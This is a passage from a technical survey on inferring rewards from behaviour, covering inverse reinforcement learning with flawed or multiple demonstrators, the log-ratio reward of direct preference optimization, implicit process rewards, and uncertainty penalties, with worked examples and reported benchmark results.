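Each choice of values and penalties gives one reward that fits. The algorithm needs the dataset to estimate, by counting, the expected value of the next state and which actions the expert takes. It then subtracts an amount, confusingly called a bonus, that is at least as large as the likely error in these estimates. Like the penalty in offline reinforcement learning, the bonus is larger for actions with fewer records. It is also larger when an action's possible next states differ more in value.

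With high probability, each estimated reward is then no higher than the reward that the same values and penalties would give if the environment and the expert were known exactly. Zhao and colleagues show that the guarantee for choosing by a lower bound therefore extends to planning. Someone who plans with the estimated reward loses at most the error in the estimated return of the policy that is best under the exact reward, however much the estimates undervalue other policies.

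For small errors, the algorithm needs a similar number of recorded runs to offline reinforcement learning with a known reward, apart from a factor that depends on how many choices of values the analyst wants to cover. Zhao and colleagues also prove that no algorithm could do much better in the worst case, at least in how the number of runs depends on the number of states and the accuracy.

The bonus protects against sampling error. Each estimate is a lower bound on the exact reward with the same values and penalties, but the algorithm does not identify which values and penalties are the agent's. For the two-state agent, this approach would give a good lower bound on the reward with D = 0 and another on the reward with D = 10, and more data would tighten both.

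Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025) prove in *Reward Compatibility* that, without extra assumptions, no algorithm can efficiently learn the whole feasible set when there are very many states, even if the rewards and transitions are linear combinations of known features. They instead score each reward by the best return possible under it minus the expert's return, so a score of zero means that the reward is in the feasible set. In one of their examples, a reward gives 0.99 for the expert's action and 1 for a different action, so its score is 0.01 and it is almost compatible with the expert. Another reward has the same score but a different best action. They regard the equal scores as correct, because observing the expert gives no information about the actions it did not take.

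With offline data, a reward's score may depend on parts of the environment that the dataset does not cover, so Lazzati and colleagues introduce robust versions of the score that consider every environment that agrees with the data. The best-case score comes from the environment in which the reward fits the expert best, and the worst-case score from the one in which it fits worst. Suppose a reward gives 1 for entering a room behind a door that nobody in the dataset tried. The fit is poor if the door opens, because the expert passed up an easy reward, but it may be perfect if the door is locked.

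Keeping only the rewards with a good worst-case score makes the later decision less cautious, because it leaves fewer rewards to test a plan against. Someone who wants a pessimistic plan should keep every reward with a good *best-case* score.

### Watching the policy in more than one environment

More records from the same environment do not narrow the range of D, but records from a different environment can. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out when this is enough to identify the reward. They assume that the analyst observes soft-optimal policies in two environments that have the same states, actions and reward but different transition probabilities or discount factors. Each policy gives an expression for the reward, with its own unknown state values. Since the reward is the same,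 the two expressions are equal:

λ log π₁(a|s) + v₁(s) − γ₁ E₁[v₁(s′)] = λ log π₂(a|s) + v₂(s) − γ₂ E₂[v₂(s′)].

Each action in each state gives one such equation, and with n states there are 2n unknown values. Adding a constant to the reward never changes behaviour, so observing behaviour cannot determine that constant. Rolland and colleagues prove that the equations determine everything else if and only if the coefficient matrix has rank 2n − 1, meaning that 2n − 1 of the equations are independent.

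In the two-state example, the rank is 3, as required. Suppose the analyst also watches the agent in the environment where going fails half the time. The equations give D = 10 if the agent goes 57% of the time there, and D = 0 if it goes 80% of the time. The answer is not very sensitive to sampling error in this case, since frequencies of 55% and 60% would give D = 10.7 and D = 9.1.

Changing only the discount factor can be enough too. The condition is then the same as for identifying a state-only reward from a single policy. But no number of environments is enough to identify the reward when the state includes something, such as the weather, that the agent cannot affect and that changes independently of everything else. A bonus on rainy days would not change the agent's behavior.

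Identifying the whole reward is often unnecessary. If observing the agent in a third environment would not narrow the set of rewards that fit, any reward that fits the first two environments predicts the right policy in the third. Rolland and colleagues tested this in a grid world where a random wind pushes the agent. The reward was not identifiable, but after they observed experts under four wind distributions, a recovered reward gave the optimal policy for a wind distribution they had not used. In a model of a firm's investment decisions, the rank was 552, while full identification needed 799. The rewards that fit still predicted the firm's policy when productivity shocks were much larger than in the two observed environments.

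This assumes that the agent re-optimises for each environment, which a trained network with fixed weights may not do. If the network keeps the same action probabilities in both environments, and the rank condition holds, the solution is always λ log π(a|s) plus a constant, whatever the network was trained to do. The two-state agent would seem to have D = 0 only because it did not adapt. One could retrain the network in each environment, but then it might learn a different goal in each.

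Even when the method works, copying the agent in the original environment remains optimal under the reward the method finds. But the analyst can better predict how the agent will behave in other environments, and those predictions may show that its goal is wrong.

### Demonstrators that may be wrong

So far, the feasible set has contained only rewards under which the demonstrator is optimal. Loosening this requirement might let the set include the intended reward when the demonstrator is a flawed policy. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) declare a suboptimality level for each demonstrator, which is the most return it could be losing under the true reward. They keep only the rewards under which no demonstrator loses more than its declared level. They also require rewards to be non-negative and to sum to 1 over all states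 and actions, which prevents unlimited regret.

With only one demonstrator, loosening the set of rewards may not change the cautious decision much. Suppose there is one state with two actions, a and b, and the demonstrator always takes a. If the demonstrator's declared level is 0.1, then b can be better than a by at most 0.1, but a can be better than b by as much as 1. The policy with the smallest worst-case regret takes a 91% of the time.

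The scores of Lazzati and colleagues allow a lower limit on the expert's loss as well as an upper one, so the analyst can make the stronger assumption that the demonstrator is definitely losing something. If b is the only alternative to a, any lower limit above zero means that b is the right choice. But suppose there is a third action, c, and the demonstrator is known to be losing between 0.1 and 0.2. Either b or c must be better than a, but the analyst doesn't know which, and the other could be much worse. Always taking a has a regret of at most 0.2. Splitting the choice evenly between b and c could have a regret of 0.3, which happens if the rewards are 0.4 for a, 0.6 for b and 0 for c. Copying the demonstrator again gives the smallest worst-case regret, even though the analyst is certain that a is not the best action.

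Several demonstrators with different faults are more informative. Kim and colleagues prove that adding a demonstrator never enlarges the set, and that it shrinks the set if the new demonstrator has a low enough declared level and spends enough time on states and actions the others never visited. The set can also come close to the set an optimal demonstrator would give, even if none of the actual demonstrators is close to optimal. This requires, roughly, that for every reward that would make the optimal policy look bad, some demonstrator would exceed its declared level under that reward.

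One test of this method used a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals as shortcuts. Each demonstrator knew how to use only one portal. With one demonstrator, the optimal policy lost 0.389 under the recovered reward, and with all 20 it lost only 0.043. The loss for a standard maximum-entropy method fell only from 0.564 to 0.550, since it gives high rewards to common behaviour and most demonstrators ignored any given portal. In a test with a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, each of five demonstrators could use one arithmetic tool correctly. The learned scores ranked the correct answer above a nearly correct one 64% of the time with one demonstrator and 75% with five. The maximum-entropy method averaged 32%, which is worse than chance.

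These are good results for learning from flawed demonstrators, but they are not about pessimism. The set usually still contains many rewards, and Kim and colleagues make an optimistic choice among them. They choose the reward that most favours the demonstrators over a baseline policy that they assume to be much worse, such as a language model before fine-tuning. The demonstrators' different faults also help. Policies trained on the same flawed reward would probably share its errors, and adding more of them would not rule out the rewards that do not penalise those errors.

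The guarantees also assume that the declared levels are high enough to include the rewards the analyst is looking for. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that these levels may be unknown in practice, and suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while monitoring performance on validation data. If the analyst declares a level of 0.05 for a policy that loses 0.2 under the intended reward, that level excludes the intended reward, and further recordings of the policy will not correct the error.

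## The log-ratio reward of direct preference optimization

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from a demonstrator's behaviour and an assumption about how good that behaviour is. Direct preference optimization (DPO) instead trains a language model on labels from people who compare two responses to a prompt and pick the better one. Anyone who has the model's weights can compute the exact probability of any response, and can then read out a reward with one line of arithmetic and no rollouts.

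*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proposed DPO to replace a two-stage procedure. Developers first fit a reward model to the comparisons, then use reinforcement learning to raise the language model's score on it, with a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. The second stage takes a lot of compute and is often unstable. DPO aims at the same optimum with a single classification loss.

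### From a reward to a policy and back

The best policy under a KL penalty, as before, multiplies each reference probability by exp(r/β) and rescales. For a prompt x and a response y, this is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β).

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward as the log-ratio reward plus a constant for the prompt:

r(x, y) = β log [π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

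To check that π* is the best policy, we can put this expression for r into the objective, which is expected reward − β KL(π, π_ref). The reference probabilities cancel, which leaves

β log Z(x) − β KL(π, π*).

Only the second term depends on π, and the divergence is positive unless π equals π*, so π* is the unique best policy.

Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, which makes it far too expensive to compute. Rafailov and colleagues avoid it by using the Bradley-Terry model, a standard model of comparisons, in which the probability that a labeller prefers y₁ to y₂ is

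σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)).

Both rewards contain the same β log Z(x), so it disappears from the difference. What remains depends only on the two policies, and one can train the language model directly by minimising

−log σ(β log [π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log [π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)]),

where y_w is the response the labeller preferred and y_l the one the labeller rejected. Each training step raises the probability of y_w and lowers that of y_l, and the step is larger for pairs that the current model still ranks wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting the model can degenerate.

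In the introductory example, the reference policy gave response A a probability of 90% and response B 10%, the rewards were 0 and 1, and training at β = 1 raised B to 23%. The log-ratio rewards are log(0.768/0.9) = −0.16 for A and log(0.232/0.1) = 0.84 for B. Both are lower than the original rewards by log Z(x) = 0.16. The difference between them is still 1, which corresponds to labellers who prefer B 73% of the time.

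### What the formula loses

Log-ratio rewards are not comparable across prompts. Suppose a second prompt has the same reference probabilities as the first, but both responses are bad, with rewards of −5 and −4. Labellers would still prefer the second response 73% of the time, training would produce the same probabilities, and the log-ratio rewards would again be −0.16 and 0.84. A rule such as "do not answer if the reward might be below zero" would treat the two prompts identically.

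For every log-ratio reward, the average of exp(reward/β) over the reference policy's responses to a prompt is exactly 1. The reward therefore measures how much better a response is than the reference policy's usual responses to that prompt, however good or bad those are. An explicit reward model (a network with a separate output for the score) has a similar problem if it learns from the same comparisons, because adding any function of the prompt to a reward changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy. Rafailov and colleagues call this a well-known underspecification in this family of preference models.

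The log-ratio equals the labellers' reward, up to that constant, only if the policy is exactly optimal for that reward. This requires the labellers' choices to follow the Bradley-Terry model and training to find the right probability for every response, most of which no labeller saw.

The scale of the reward is especially fragile. Suppose labellers would prefer B to A 73% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1, but the dataset contains only one label for this pair, in favour of B. The loss is 0.69 when the gap is 0, 0.31 when it is 1 and 0.05 when it is 3, so training on this pair alone keeps increasing the gap past 1. Conflicting labels on similar prompts may limit this growth, as may stopping early. Someone who subtracts a fixed safety margin from the log-ratio reward would then be more or less cautious depending on how many passes over the data the developers made. Explicit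 reward models have this problem too, but with DPO a bigger gap also means a policy farther from its reference.

The log-ratio reward also depends on the choice of reference model. Public preference datasets often contain responses from a model that is not available. In that case, Rafailov and colleagues suggest fine-tuning a model on the preferred responses and using it as the reference, which reduces the mismatch with the model that produced the data. A different substitute reference would give different rewards.

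### Accuracy against explicit reward models

The usual test of a reward model is its accuracy, the share of new labelled pairs in which the preferred response gets the higher reward. Guessing gives 50%. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared the accuracy of the log-ratio reward with that of explicit reward models. They trained both kinds from the same three language models, with 2 to 7 billion parameters, each time on one of three preference datasets. They then tested each on held-out pairs from the same dataset and on five other datasets covering chat, summarisation and question answering.

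On held-out pairs, the log-ratio reward and the explicit model were about equally accurate, with the explicit model more accurate in 52% of experiments. On the other datasets, it was more accurate in over 90% of experiments. Across all the settings with a shift between training and test data, the log-ratio reward was 3% less accurate on average and 7% at worst. Lin and colleagues also changed prompts and responses separately. In one experiment, the models were trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles. In the other, the prompts came from the same source but newer models had written the responses. The log-ratio reward was less accurate in both.

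Even a 3% gap had practical effects in iterative DPO, where a model writes new responses, a reward model labels them, and the model trains again on the new labels. Before these extra rounds, a small model's win rate against GPT-4 on an instruction-following benchmark was 10.1%. After two rounds, it was 13.9% with labels from an explicit reward model and 11.1% with labels from the log-ratio reward. The log-ratio reward therefore helped, but its gain was only about a quarter of the explicit reward model's.

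*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) shows that a DPO model can recognise good responses accurately without learning to write them, so the need to learn both does not explain the gap, at least for accuracy. A log-ratio reward can rank every correct answer above every incorrect one by a margin δ while the probability of writing a correct answer rises by a factor of at most exp(δ/β). If the reference policy finds a correct answer once in a billion attempts and δ is five times β, the trained policy may find one only once in about seven million. An experiment confirmed this with a puzzle in which the model must find a route through a graph that visits every point once and returns to the start. The log-ratio reward picked out the valid route 99.3% of the time on new graphs, slightly more than the explicit model's 98.0%, although the same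 language model never produced a valid route.

Their own explanation is that the two methods treat wording differently. An explicit reward model computes its score from the network's internal representation of the whole response. Responses with similar meanings tend to have similar representations, so raising the score of one tends to raise the score of the other. DPO raises the probability of particular tokens (words or parts of words). The probabilities at each position sum to one, so making "yes" more likely can make "certainly" less likely there, even when both express the same answer.

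Razin and colleagues tested this with prompts that ask a model whether it agrees with a statement. They wrote four responses that agree and four that disagree, and labelled agreement as preferred. Both kinds of reward model learned the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit model was still right every time, but the log-ratio reward was right about 2% of the time.

A small invented case shows how this can happen. Suppose the reference policy says "I agree" with probability 0.3, "That's right" with 0.3 and "I disagree" with 0.4, and the labels compare only the first and the third. Here are two policies that fit the labels equally well, with log-ratio rewards at β = 1 in brackets:

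| Response | Reference | Policy 1 | Policy 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I agree" | 0.30 | 0.80 (0.98) | 0.46 (0.42) |
| "That's right" | 0.30 | 0.05 (−1.79) | 0.46 (0.42) |
| "I disagree" | 0.40 | 0.15 (−0.98) | 0.09 (−1.54) |

The gap between "I agree" and "I disagree" is 1.96 under both policies, so their training loss is the same. But Policy 1 has learned only to say "I agree", while Policy 2 has learned to agree in general. Under Policy 1 the log-ratio reward ranks "That's right" below "I disagree", which accurately describes Policy 1. The formula can express the right ranking, since Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, any reward can be represented by some policy up to a constant for each prompt, but training tends to find policies more like Policy 1.

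The 2% accuracy also matters for pessimism, because it means the reward was consistently wrong, not merely noisy. The result hardly varied across four language models and three random seeds, so an error bar based on disagreement between repeated training runs would probably have been narrow and centered on the wrong value.

With real preference data the picture is more mixed. Razin and colleagues trained six language models on either general chat data or mathematics data and averaged the accuracies:

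| Training data | Test data | Explicit model | Log-ratio reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Held-out chat | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | The same chat, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Held-out mathematics | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics from another source | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

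The fifth row is the clearest failure, because the log-ratio reward fell from near-perfect accuracy to guessing on the same subject. But the third row favors the log-ratio reward by ten points, and Razin and colleagues leave the reason to future work. Their results also differ from those of Lin and colleagues, who found no gap on held-out data and a consistent disadvantage for the log-ratio reward elsewhere. Lin and colleagues did not train on mathematics, and their main comparison did not test on mathematics and code alone, which may account for some of the difference. The log-ratio reward seems to depend more on wording, but these results do not establish that it is always the worse of the two.

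Accuracy also ignores how large the reward gaps are. Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) provide some evidence that their size is informative in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*. They used an existing DPO model and its reference to compute the gap between the preferred and the rejected response for every pair in four datasets, then trained other models on the 10% of pairs with the smallest gaps, including negative ones. Gaps can be compared across prompts because the prompt constant cancels within each pair.

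On all four datasets, explicit reward models trained on the selected 10% were more accurate overall than those trained on a random 10%, for example 75.9% against 71.9% on one dataset. They beat models trained on the full data on only one dataset. DPO models trained on the selected data had higher win rates, as scored by an automated judge, than DPO models trained on the full data on three of the four datasets. The gaps therefore contain information useful for training other models. However, a small gap does not necessarily mean that the reward is uncertain, since the two responses may be equally good.

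### Scoring the steps of a solution

The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its log-ratio is a sum with one term per token. This suggests using each term as a reward for its token, and the sum over one step of a solution as a reward for that step. A model that scores steps is called a process reward model. Training one normally requires a label for every step, and these labels often come from finishing the solution many times from each step and counting how many attempts succeed.

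Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards Without Process Labels*, show that the log-ratio of a partial response has an exact meaning. Suppose the first t tokens are fixed and the reference policy writes the rest. Averaged over the possible endings, the ratio π(y)/π_ref(y) for the whole response is

[π(first t tokens) / π_ref(first t tokens)] × Σ π(ending | first t tokens).

The reference probabilities of the endings have cancelled, and the sum equals 1 because the trained policy has to end the response somehow. Since π(y)/π_ref(y) is exp(r(y)/β), where r is the log-ratio reward of the complete response, taking logarithms gives

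β log [π(first t tokens) / π_ref(first t tokens)] = β log E_ref[exp(r(y)/β) | first t tokens].

The left side is the sum of the first t token terms. The right side is a kind of average of the final reward over the ways the reference policy might finish. The score for a step is how much the step changes this average.

Yuan and colleagues also prove that the average lies between the mean of the final reward and its maximum, approaching the mean when β is large and the maximum when β is small. If half of the endings have a reward of 1 and half have 0, the score is 0.62 at β = 1 and 0.97 at β = 0.05, the value they used. They suggest that scoring above the mean may be an advantage, because the mean may be too low when the model finishing the solutions is weak. For anyone who wants to be cautious, however, a score as close to the maximum as 0.97 is optimistic, because it rates a partial solution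 by roughly the best way to finish it.

The result is an identity that holds for any two language models. It gives the prospects of a partial response under the *extracted* reward. Whether those prospects are related to correct mathematics depends on training.

Yuan and colleagues had an 8-billion-parameter Llama model write eight solutions to each of 33,000 mathematics problems, and labelled only whether the final answers were right. They trained log-ratio rewards on these labels with several losses, including DPO's. To test the rewards, they had three models, including the one that wrote the training solutions, write up to 64 solutions to each of 500 problems. They then used the reward to pick one solution per problem, scoring each solution by the lowest reward among its steps.

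Using the DPO version to pick among 64 solutions raised one model's accuracy from 44.6% to 57.0%, and a much weaker model's from 9.6% to 28.8%. Averaged over all three models and over 4, 16 and 64 solutions, the DPO version reached 50.4%, compared with 47.8% for a process reward model trained on step labels from repeated attempts and 49.1% for the best of six publicly available reward models. The step-label approach needed about 39 times as much computation as the cheapest log-ratio version. Adding step labels to the log-ratio training did not help.

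Two other results make this harder to interpret. The reference was a Llama model that had already had preference training from its developer. Selecting by its plain probabilities, with no training on the mathematics data and no ratio, gave 45.8% accuracy, compared with an average of 39.1% without selection, so more than half of the improvement was available without extracting the new reward. Dropping the reference model from the scoring also did not consistently reduce accuracy.

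The DPO-trained model was the best scorer, but it solved 25.8% of problems itself, compared with 45.2% for the model before training. The version trained with KTO, a different loss, was the worst scorer and the only one that became better at solving problems, at 46.6%.

The DPO-trained model had improved according to the reward extracted from it. This is always the case, because the average log-ratio reward over the trained policy's responses is β times a KL divergence, and so at least zero, while the average over the reference policy's responses is at most zero. The log-ratio reward ranked other models' solutions well but gave high average scores to solutions from a policy that was usually wrong. This looks like over-optimization that had already happened in the policy from which the reward would be read. Picking the best of 64 solutions from another model puts much less pressure on the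 reward than training a policy on it does.

### Finding the wrong step

A good ranking of complete solutions does not imply good scores for individual steps. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, tested this with ProcessBench, a benchmark in which the task is to locate the error in a mathematical solution. They report F1 scores, which combine a method's accuracy on solutions that contain an error with its accuracy on solutions that contain none, and reach 100 for perfect performance. They compared the DPO reward and the outcome-trained version of Yuan and colleagues with Q-RM, an explicit model, and with their own method. The averages over the four parts of the benchmark are:

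| Base model | DPO reward | Outcome-trained log-ratio | Q-RM | Prefix-value method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 27.8 | 25.4 | 38.2 | 39.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4 | 42.2 | 45.3 | 45.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 27.5 | 27.9 | 27.3 | 34.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 31.9 | 30.0 | 37.7 | 38.3 |

The two older log-ratio rewards did much worse than the explicit model on two of the four base models, somewhat worse on the largest, and about the same on the smallest Llama. The differences were smaller when the task was to pick the best of several complete solutions. On Qwen3-8B, picking by the DPO reward gave a right answer 46.7% of the time on average, compared with 47.3% for Q-RM.

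Gao and colleagues blame a mismatch between training and use. The training loss depends only on the total score of a complete solution. If a correct solution has two steps and should have a total of 2, then step scores of 1 and 1 give the same loss as 3 and −1. This is consistent with the proposition of Yuan and colleagues that the scores of partial solutions follow exactly from the rewards of complete ones, because the proposition relies on the rewards of *all* possible endings and training covers only a handful. When the step scores are useless, the proposition still holds, but the rewards of the endings that nobody sampled are wrong too.

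The benchmark's solutions also differ in format from those the models trained on, which had explicit tags for stages such as assessing and verifying. A reward that depends on wording would probably do worse after such a change, as Razin and colleagues found in simpler cases.

Gao and colleagues' method keeps the log-ratio. It divides the log-ratio of every partial solution by that solution's length and trains the result to predict whether the complete solution was right. It also adds a margin between successes and failures. On Qwen3-0.6B, the method raised the F1 score from 25.4 to 39.1, slightly above the explicit model. Gao and colleagues say that the log-ratio form is not inherently unsuitable, and their results support this. Most of the improvement came from training the score at every point where it will later be used.

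Better step scores also helped when Gao and colleagues used them as rewards in reinforcement learning. The smallest Qwen model averaged 16.3% on five sets of mathematics problems after training with the prefix-value scores, against 14.0% with the DPO reward. However, the new scores only estimate how likely the model that wrote the training solutions is to succeed from a given point, so a sound step gets a low score if that model seldom succeeds from it. The chance of success also changes as the policy changes, so Gao and colleagues keep retraining the reward model on recent solutions during reinforcement learning.

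### Agents and chance

A language-model agent takes actions in an environment, such as clicking on a web page, and the environment responds. In *AgentRM*, Xia, Fan and colleagues (2025) compared reward models on nine agent tasks, including web shopping, household simulations, text games and the use of software tools. Using only three of the tasks for training, they trained an explicit model on step values from a tree search over possible actions, and a log-ratio reward on the outcomes of 16 runs per task instruction. They then used each reward to pick one of five runs by an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

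Without any selection, the agent averaged 52.7 on a scale that mostly measures how much of a task it completed. Selection by the log-ratio reward gave 54.7, and selection by the explicit model gave 61.5, with the explicit model ahead on all nine tasks. On three of them, the log-ratio reward did worse than no selection. The largest drop was in a simulation of science experiments, where the average fell from 48.5 to 35.4. When the agent had trained on the three tasks and was tested only on them, the log-ratio reward helped on each one. On a household task it tied with the explicit model at 94.8, up from 71.6. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the log-ratio reward, because the explicit model had the benefit of the tree search.

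Part of the trouble with agents is in the formula. In text generation, adding a token to a partial response always gives the same longer response. An environment can respond to the same action in different ways. The exact solution of the KL-penalised problem, without discounting, is then

β log [π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s)] = r(s, a) + E[V(s′)] − V(s),

where V is the value of a state, including future penalties. When the next state is certain, the V terms cancel as one adds up the steps, except for the value of the starting state, which is the prompt constant β log Z(x) again. With chance involved, the expected value E[V(s′)] no longer cancels against the value of the state the agent actually reaches.

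For example, suppose an agent searches a database that contains the answer half the time. The reward is 1 if the answer is there and 0 if it is not, and nothing the agent does afterwards changes it. The log-ratio for the decision to search reflects the expected 0.5 in both cases, and the later log-ratios are zero, so the successful run and the failed run have the same total. Recovering the actual rewards would require V, which the two policies do not provide, however long they are trained. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) also concludes that the exact reward cannot be recovered from the policies alone when transitions are random.

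The scores may still be useful because they measure the quality of a decision without the luck in its outcome. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) uses them to train agents. It ranks whole runs by outcome, trains a separate log-ratio model on the ranked pairs with a DPO loss, and rewards each action with that model's score as well as the outcome.

*Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* goes further and trains no reward model. It scores an agent's steps by the log-ratio of their probabilities under a published model that has been through reinforcement learning, such as Qwen3.5-9B, and under the published base version. The paper reports that the token scores add up to reliable signals about the process. This is the most direct case of reading a reward out of a finished policy, and also the one with the fewest checks. The analyst may not know β, in which case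 the scale is arbitrary. If the developer fine-tuned the model on examples before the reinforcement learning, the ratio mixes the effects of both. A reward extracted from a DPO model can at least be compared with the human labels used in training. Here a high score means only that some part of the training made the model more likely to take that step, whether or not its developers wanted it to.

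## What a penalty on an extracted reward does to the policy

To be pessimistic about a log-ratio reward, we subtract a penalty where the reward is uncertain and then find the policy that does best on the penalized reward. When a language model gives one response to one prompt, we can work out this policy exactly.

Suppose a user asks about a medicine, and the model can either name a dose or refer the user to a pharmacist. The reference policy gives each response a probability of 0.5, and preference training raises the probability of naming a dose to 0.9. With β = 1, the extracted rewards r = β log(π/π_ref) are log(0.9/0.5) = 0.59 for naming a dose and log(0.1/0.5) = −1.61 for the referral. The table shows the optimal policies under different objectives that use these rewards.

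| Change to the objective | New policy, before rescaling | Names a dose | Refers to a pharmacist |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | π | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| KL weight doubled, from β = 1 to β′ = 2 | π_ref (π/π_ref)^(β/β′) | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Penalty of 1 on both responses | π | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Penalty of 1 on naming a dose | π exp(−u/β) | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| Penalty of 1 on the referral | π exp(−u/β) | 0.96 | 0.04 |

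Optimising the extracted reward under the unchanged objective gives π again, because the KL-penalised solution multiplies π_ref by exp(r/β), which for an extracted reward equals π/π_ref. As in the derivation of DPO, the objective reduces to −β KL(q, π) for any candidate policy q, so it measures only how closely q matches π. This holds for any π, whether its training went well or badly.

### A larger KL weight

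If the KL weight increases from β to β′, the ratio π/π_ref is raised to the power β/β′, and the new policy is a blend of the trained policy and the reference. Doubling the weight takes the square root of the ratio, so odds of 9 to 1 for naming a dose become 3 to 1. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) proves this formula and uses it to try different KL weights without retraining for each one.

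Moving towards the reference is only cautious if the reference is safe. Liu and colleagues show this with a chat model asked for help making a fake credit card. The trained model strongly advises against it, but the reference model gives instructions. A blend of the two with an exponent of 1/6, which corresponds to a sixfold KL weight, declines to endorse crime but then gives an overview of how to do it.

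A KL weight below β pushes the policy further from the reference than training did. With an exponent of 10, the credit card response starts to lose coherence. *DeRaDiff* (2026), which applies the same formula to image generators, describes exponents between 0 and 1 as the most stable. With no KL penalty at all, the best policy always gives the response with the highest ratio of trained to reference probability, which may be a very unlikely response. A strange response whose probability rose from one in a million to one in ten thousand has an extracted reward of 4.6, far above the 0.59 for naming a dose.

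### A penalty on the reward

A penalty that is the same for every response to a prompt multiplies all the probabilities by the same factor, which cancels when they are rescaled to sum to one. Subtracting a large penalty from every possible answer to an unfamiliar question therefore does not make the model more careful. The penalty could still work if it exempted a cautious response, such as the referral.

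When the penalty u(x, y) varies by response, the new policy is π exp(−u/β), rescaled to sum to 1. A penalty of 1 on naming a dose reduces its weight from 0.9 to 0.33, which is a probability of 0.77 after rescaling. Doubling the KL weight happens to give a similar result, but a larger KL weight can only move the policy towards the reference, whereas putting the same penalty on the referral instead makes the model name a dose 96% of the time. The referral becomes the more likely response only when the penalty on naming a dose exceeds the penalty on the referral by more than log 9 = 2.2.

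Any caution added for uncertainty in the extracted reward therefore comes from u. The probabilities of a single policy and its reference are not enough to calculate a suitable u. Suppose one developer trained a policy on 50 unreliable labels and another used five million good ones, and both policies name a dose 90% of the time. Any formula that uses only the probabilities gives both policies the same penalty. Some obvious formulas also have odd effects. Penalizing each response by half of its own log-ratio reward is the same as doubling the KL weight. Penalizing each response by −log π(y|x), which is larger when the policy gives it a lower probability, squares the policy's probabilities before rescaling, so the rate of naming a dose rises from 90% to 99%.

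### The protection already in the KL penalty

The KL penalty itself provides some robustness. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) shows that maximising a reward with this kind of penalty is equivalent to maximising the worst case over a limited set of altered rewards. In the single-step case, an opponent can subtract an amount d(y) from the reward of each response, provided that the average of exp(d(y)/β) over the reference policy's responses is at most 1. The opponent's most harmful choice against π is d(y) = β log(π/π_ref). This is the log-ratio reward itself, so an opponent facing the extracted reward would reduce it to zero for every response.

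The opponent's limits depend only on the reference policy and β. In the example, the opponent can subtract at most 0.69 from either response's reward. A response with a reference probability of one in a million could lose up to 13.8. So the KL penalty guards more strongly against unusual responses, which is useful if the reference resembles the policy that produced the data. But the number of labels doesn't affect this protection.

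*Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) argues that the KL penalty is weak where it matters most. During training, the model sometimes samples a bad response that it considers improbable. The penalty on that sample is β log(π/π_ref), which is small or even negative for such a response. If the reward model wrongly gives the response a high score, nothing stops training from reinforcing it. Zhai and colleagues therefore maximise

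r − β₁ log(π/π_ref) − β₂ u,

where u is the standard deviation of the scores from several reward models. The separate weights let a developer increase caution about the reward without pulling the model back towards the reference.

### Uncertainty without a reward model

*Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (Houliston, Pace and colleagues, 2024) builds the reward-minus-uncertainty objective into DPO. The derivation follows ordinary DPO with r − u in place of r, which adds u(y_w) − u(y_l) to the reward gap inside the loss. The training step is smaller when the preferred response is the more uncertain one. Similar uncertainties on the two responses cancel.

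Because of this cancellation, Houliston and colleagues prefer to *multiply* each reward by exp(−u/τ), where τ is a constant. Multiplying is harder to justify for log-ratio rewards, because a factor below 1 raises a negative reward. In the medicine example, uncertainty that halves the referral's reward from −1.61 to −0.80 raises its probability from 10% to 20%. The result also depends on the unknown constant for each prompt, which Houliston and colleagues treat as negligible.

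Small GPT-2 models were trained with penalties from five reward models. On 500 test prompts, the model with a multiplied penalty scored 0.10, compared with 0.00 for plain DPO and 0.02 for the best model with a subtractive penalty, with standard errors of about 0.01. The evidence is weak because the same five reward models did the scoring, and they gave the better response a higher score only about two-thirds of the time. When asked which herbs cure cancer, one model with a subtractive penalty gave a list that included "Lampshade". That answer scored 3.1, while the human-preferred answer, which warned against using herbs, scored 0.6. The reported uncertainties were 0.27 and 0.25, so a penalty based on them would hardly have changed the gap between the two scores.

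Houliston and colleagues also sketch a version without a reward model, in which u is the uncertainty of β log(π/π_ref) itself. They did not test it. One of their suggestions is to estimate u from the policy's predictive entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many responses to a prompt. Subtracting this from the reward has no effect because it is one number per prompt, so they propose adding it to the reward gap in the loss instead. This weakens training on the prompts with the largest values. But high entropy may just mean that a prompt has many good responses, as with a request for a poem. The printed estimate also lacks a minus sign, so as written it would weaken training on the prompts where the model is most certain.

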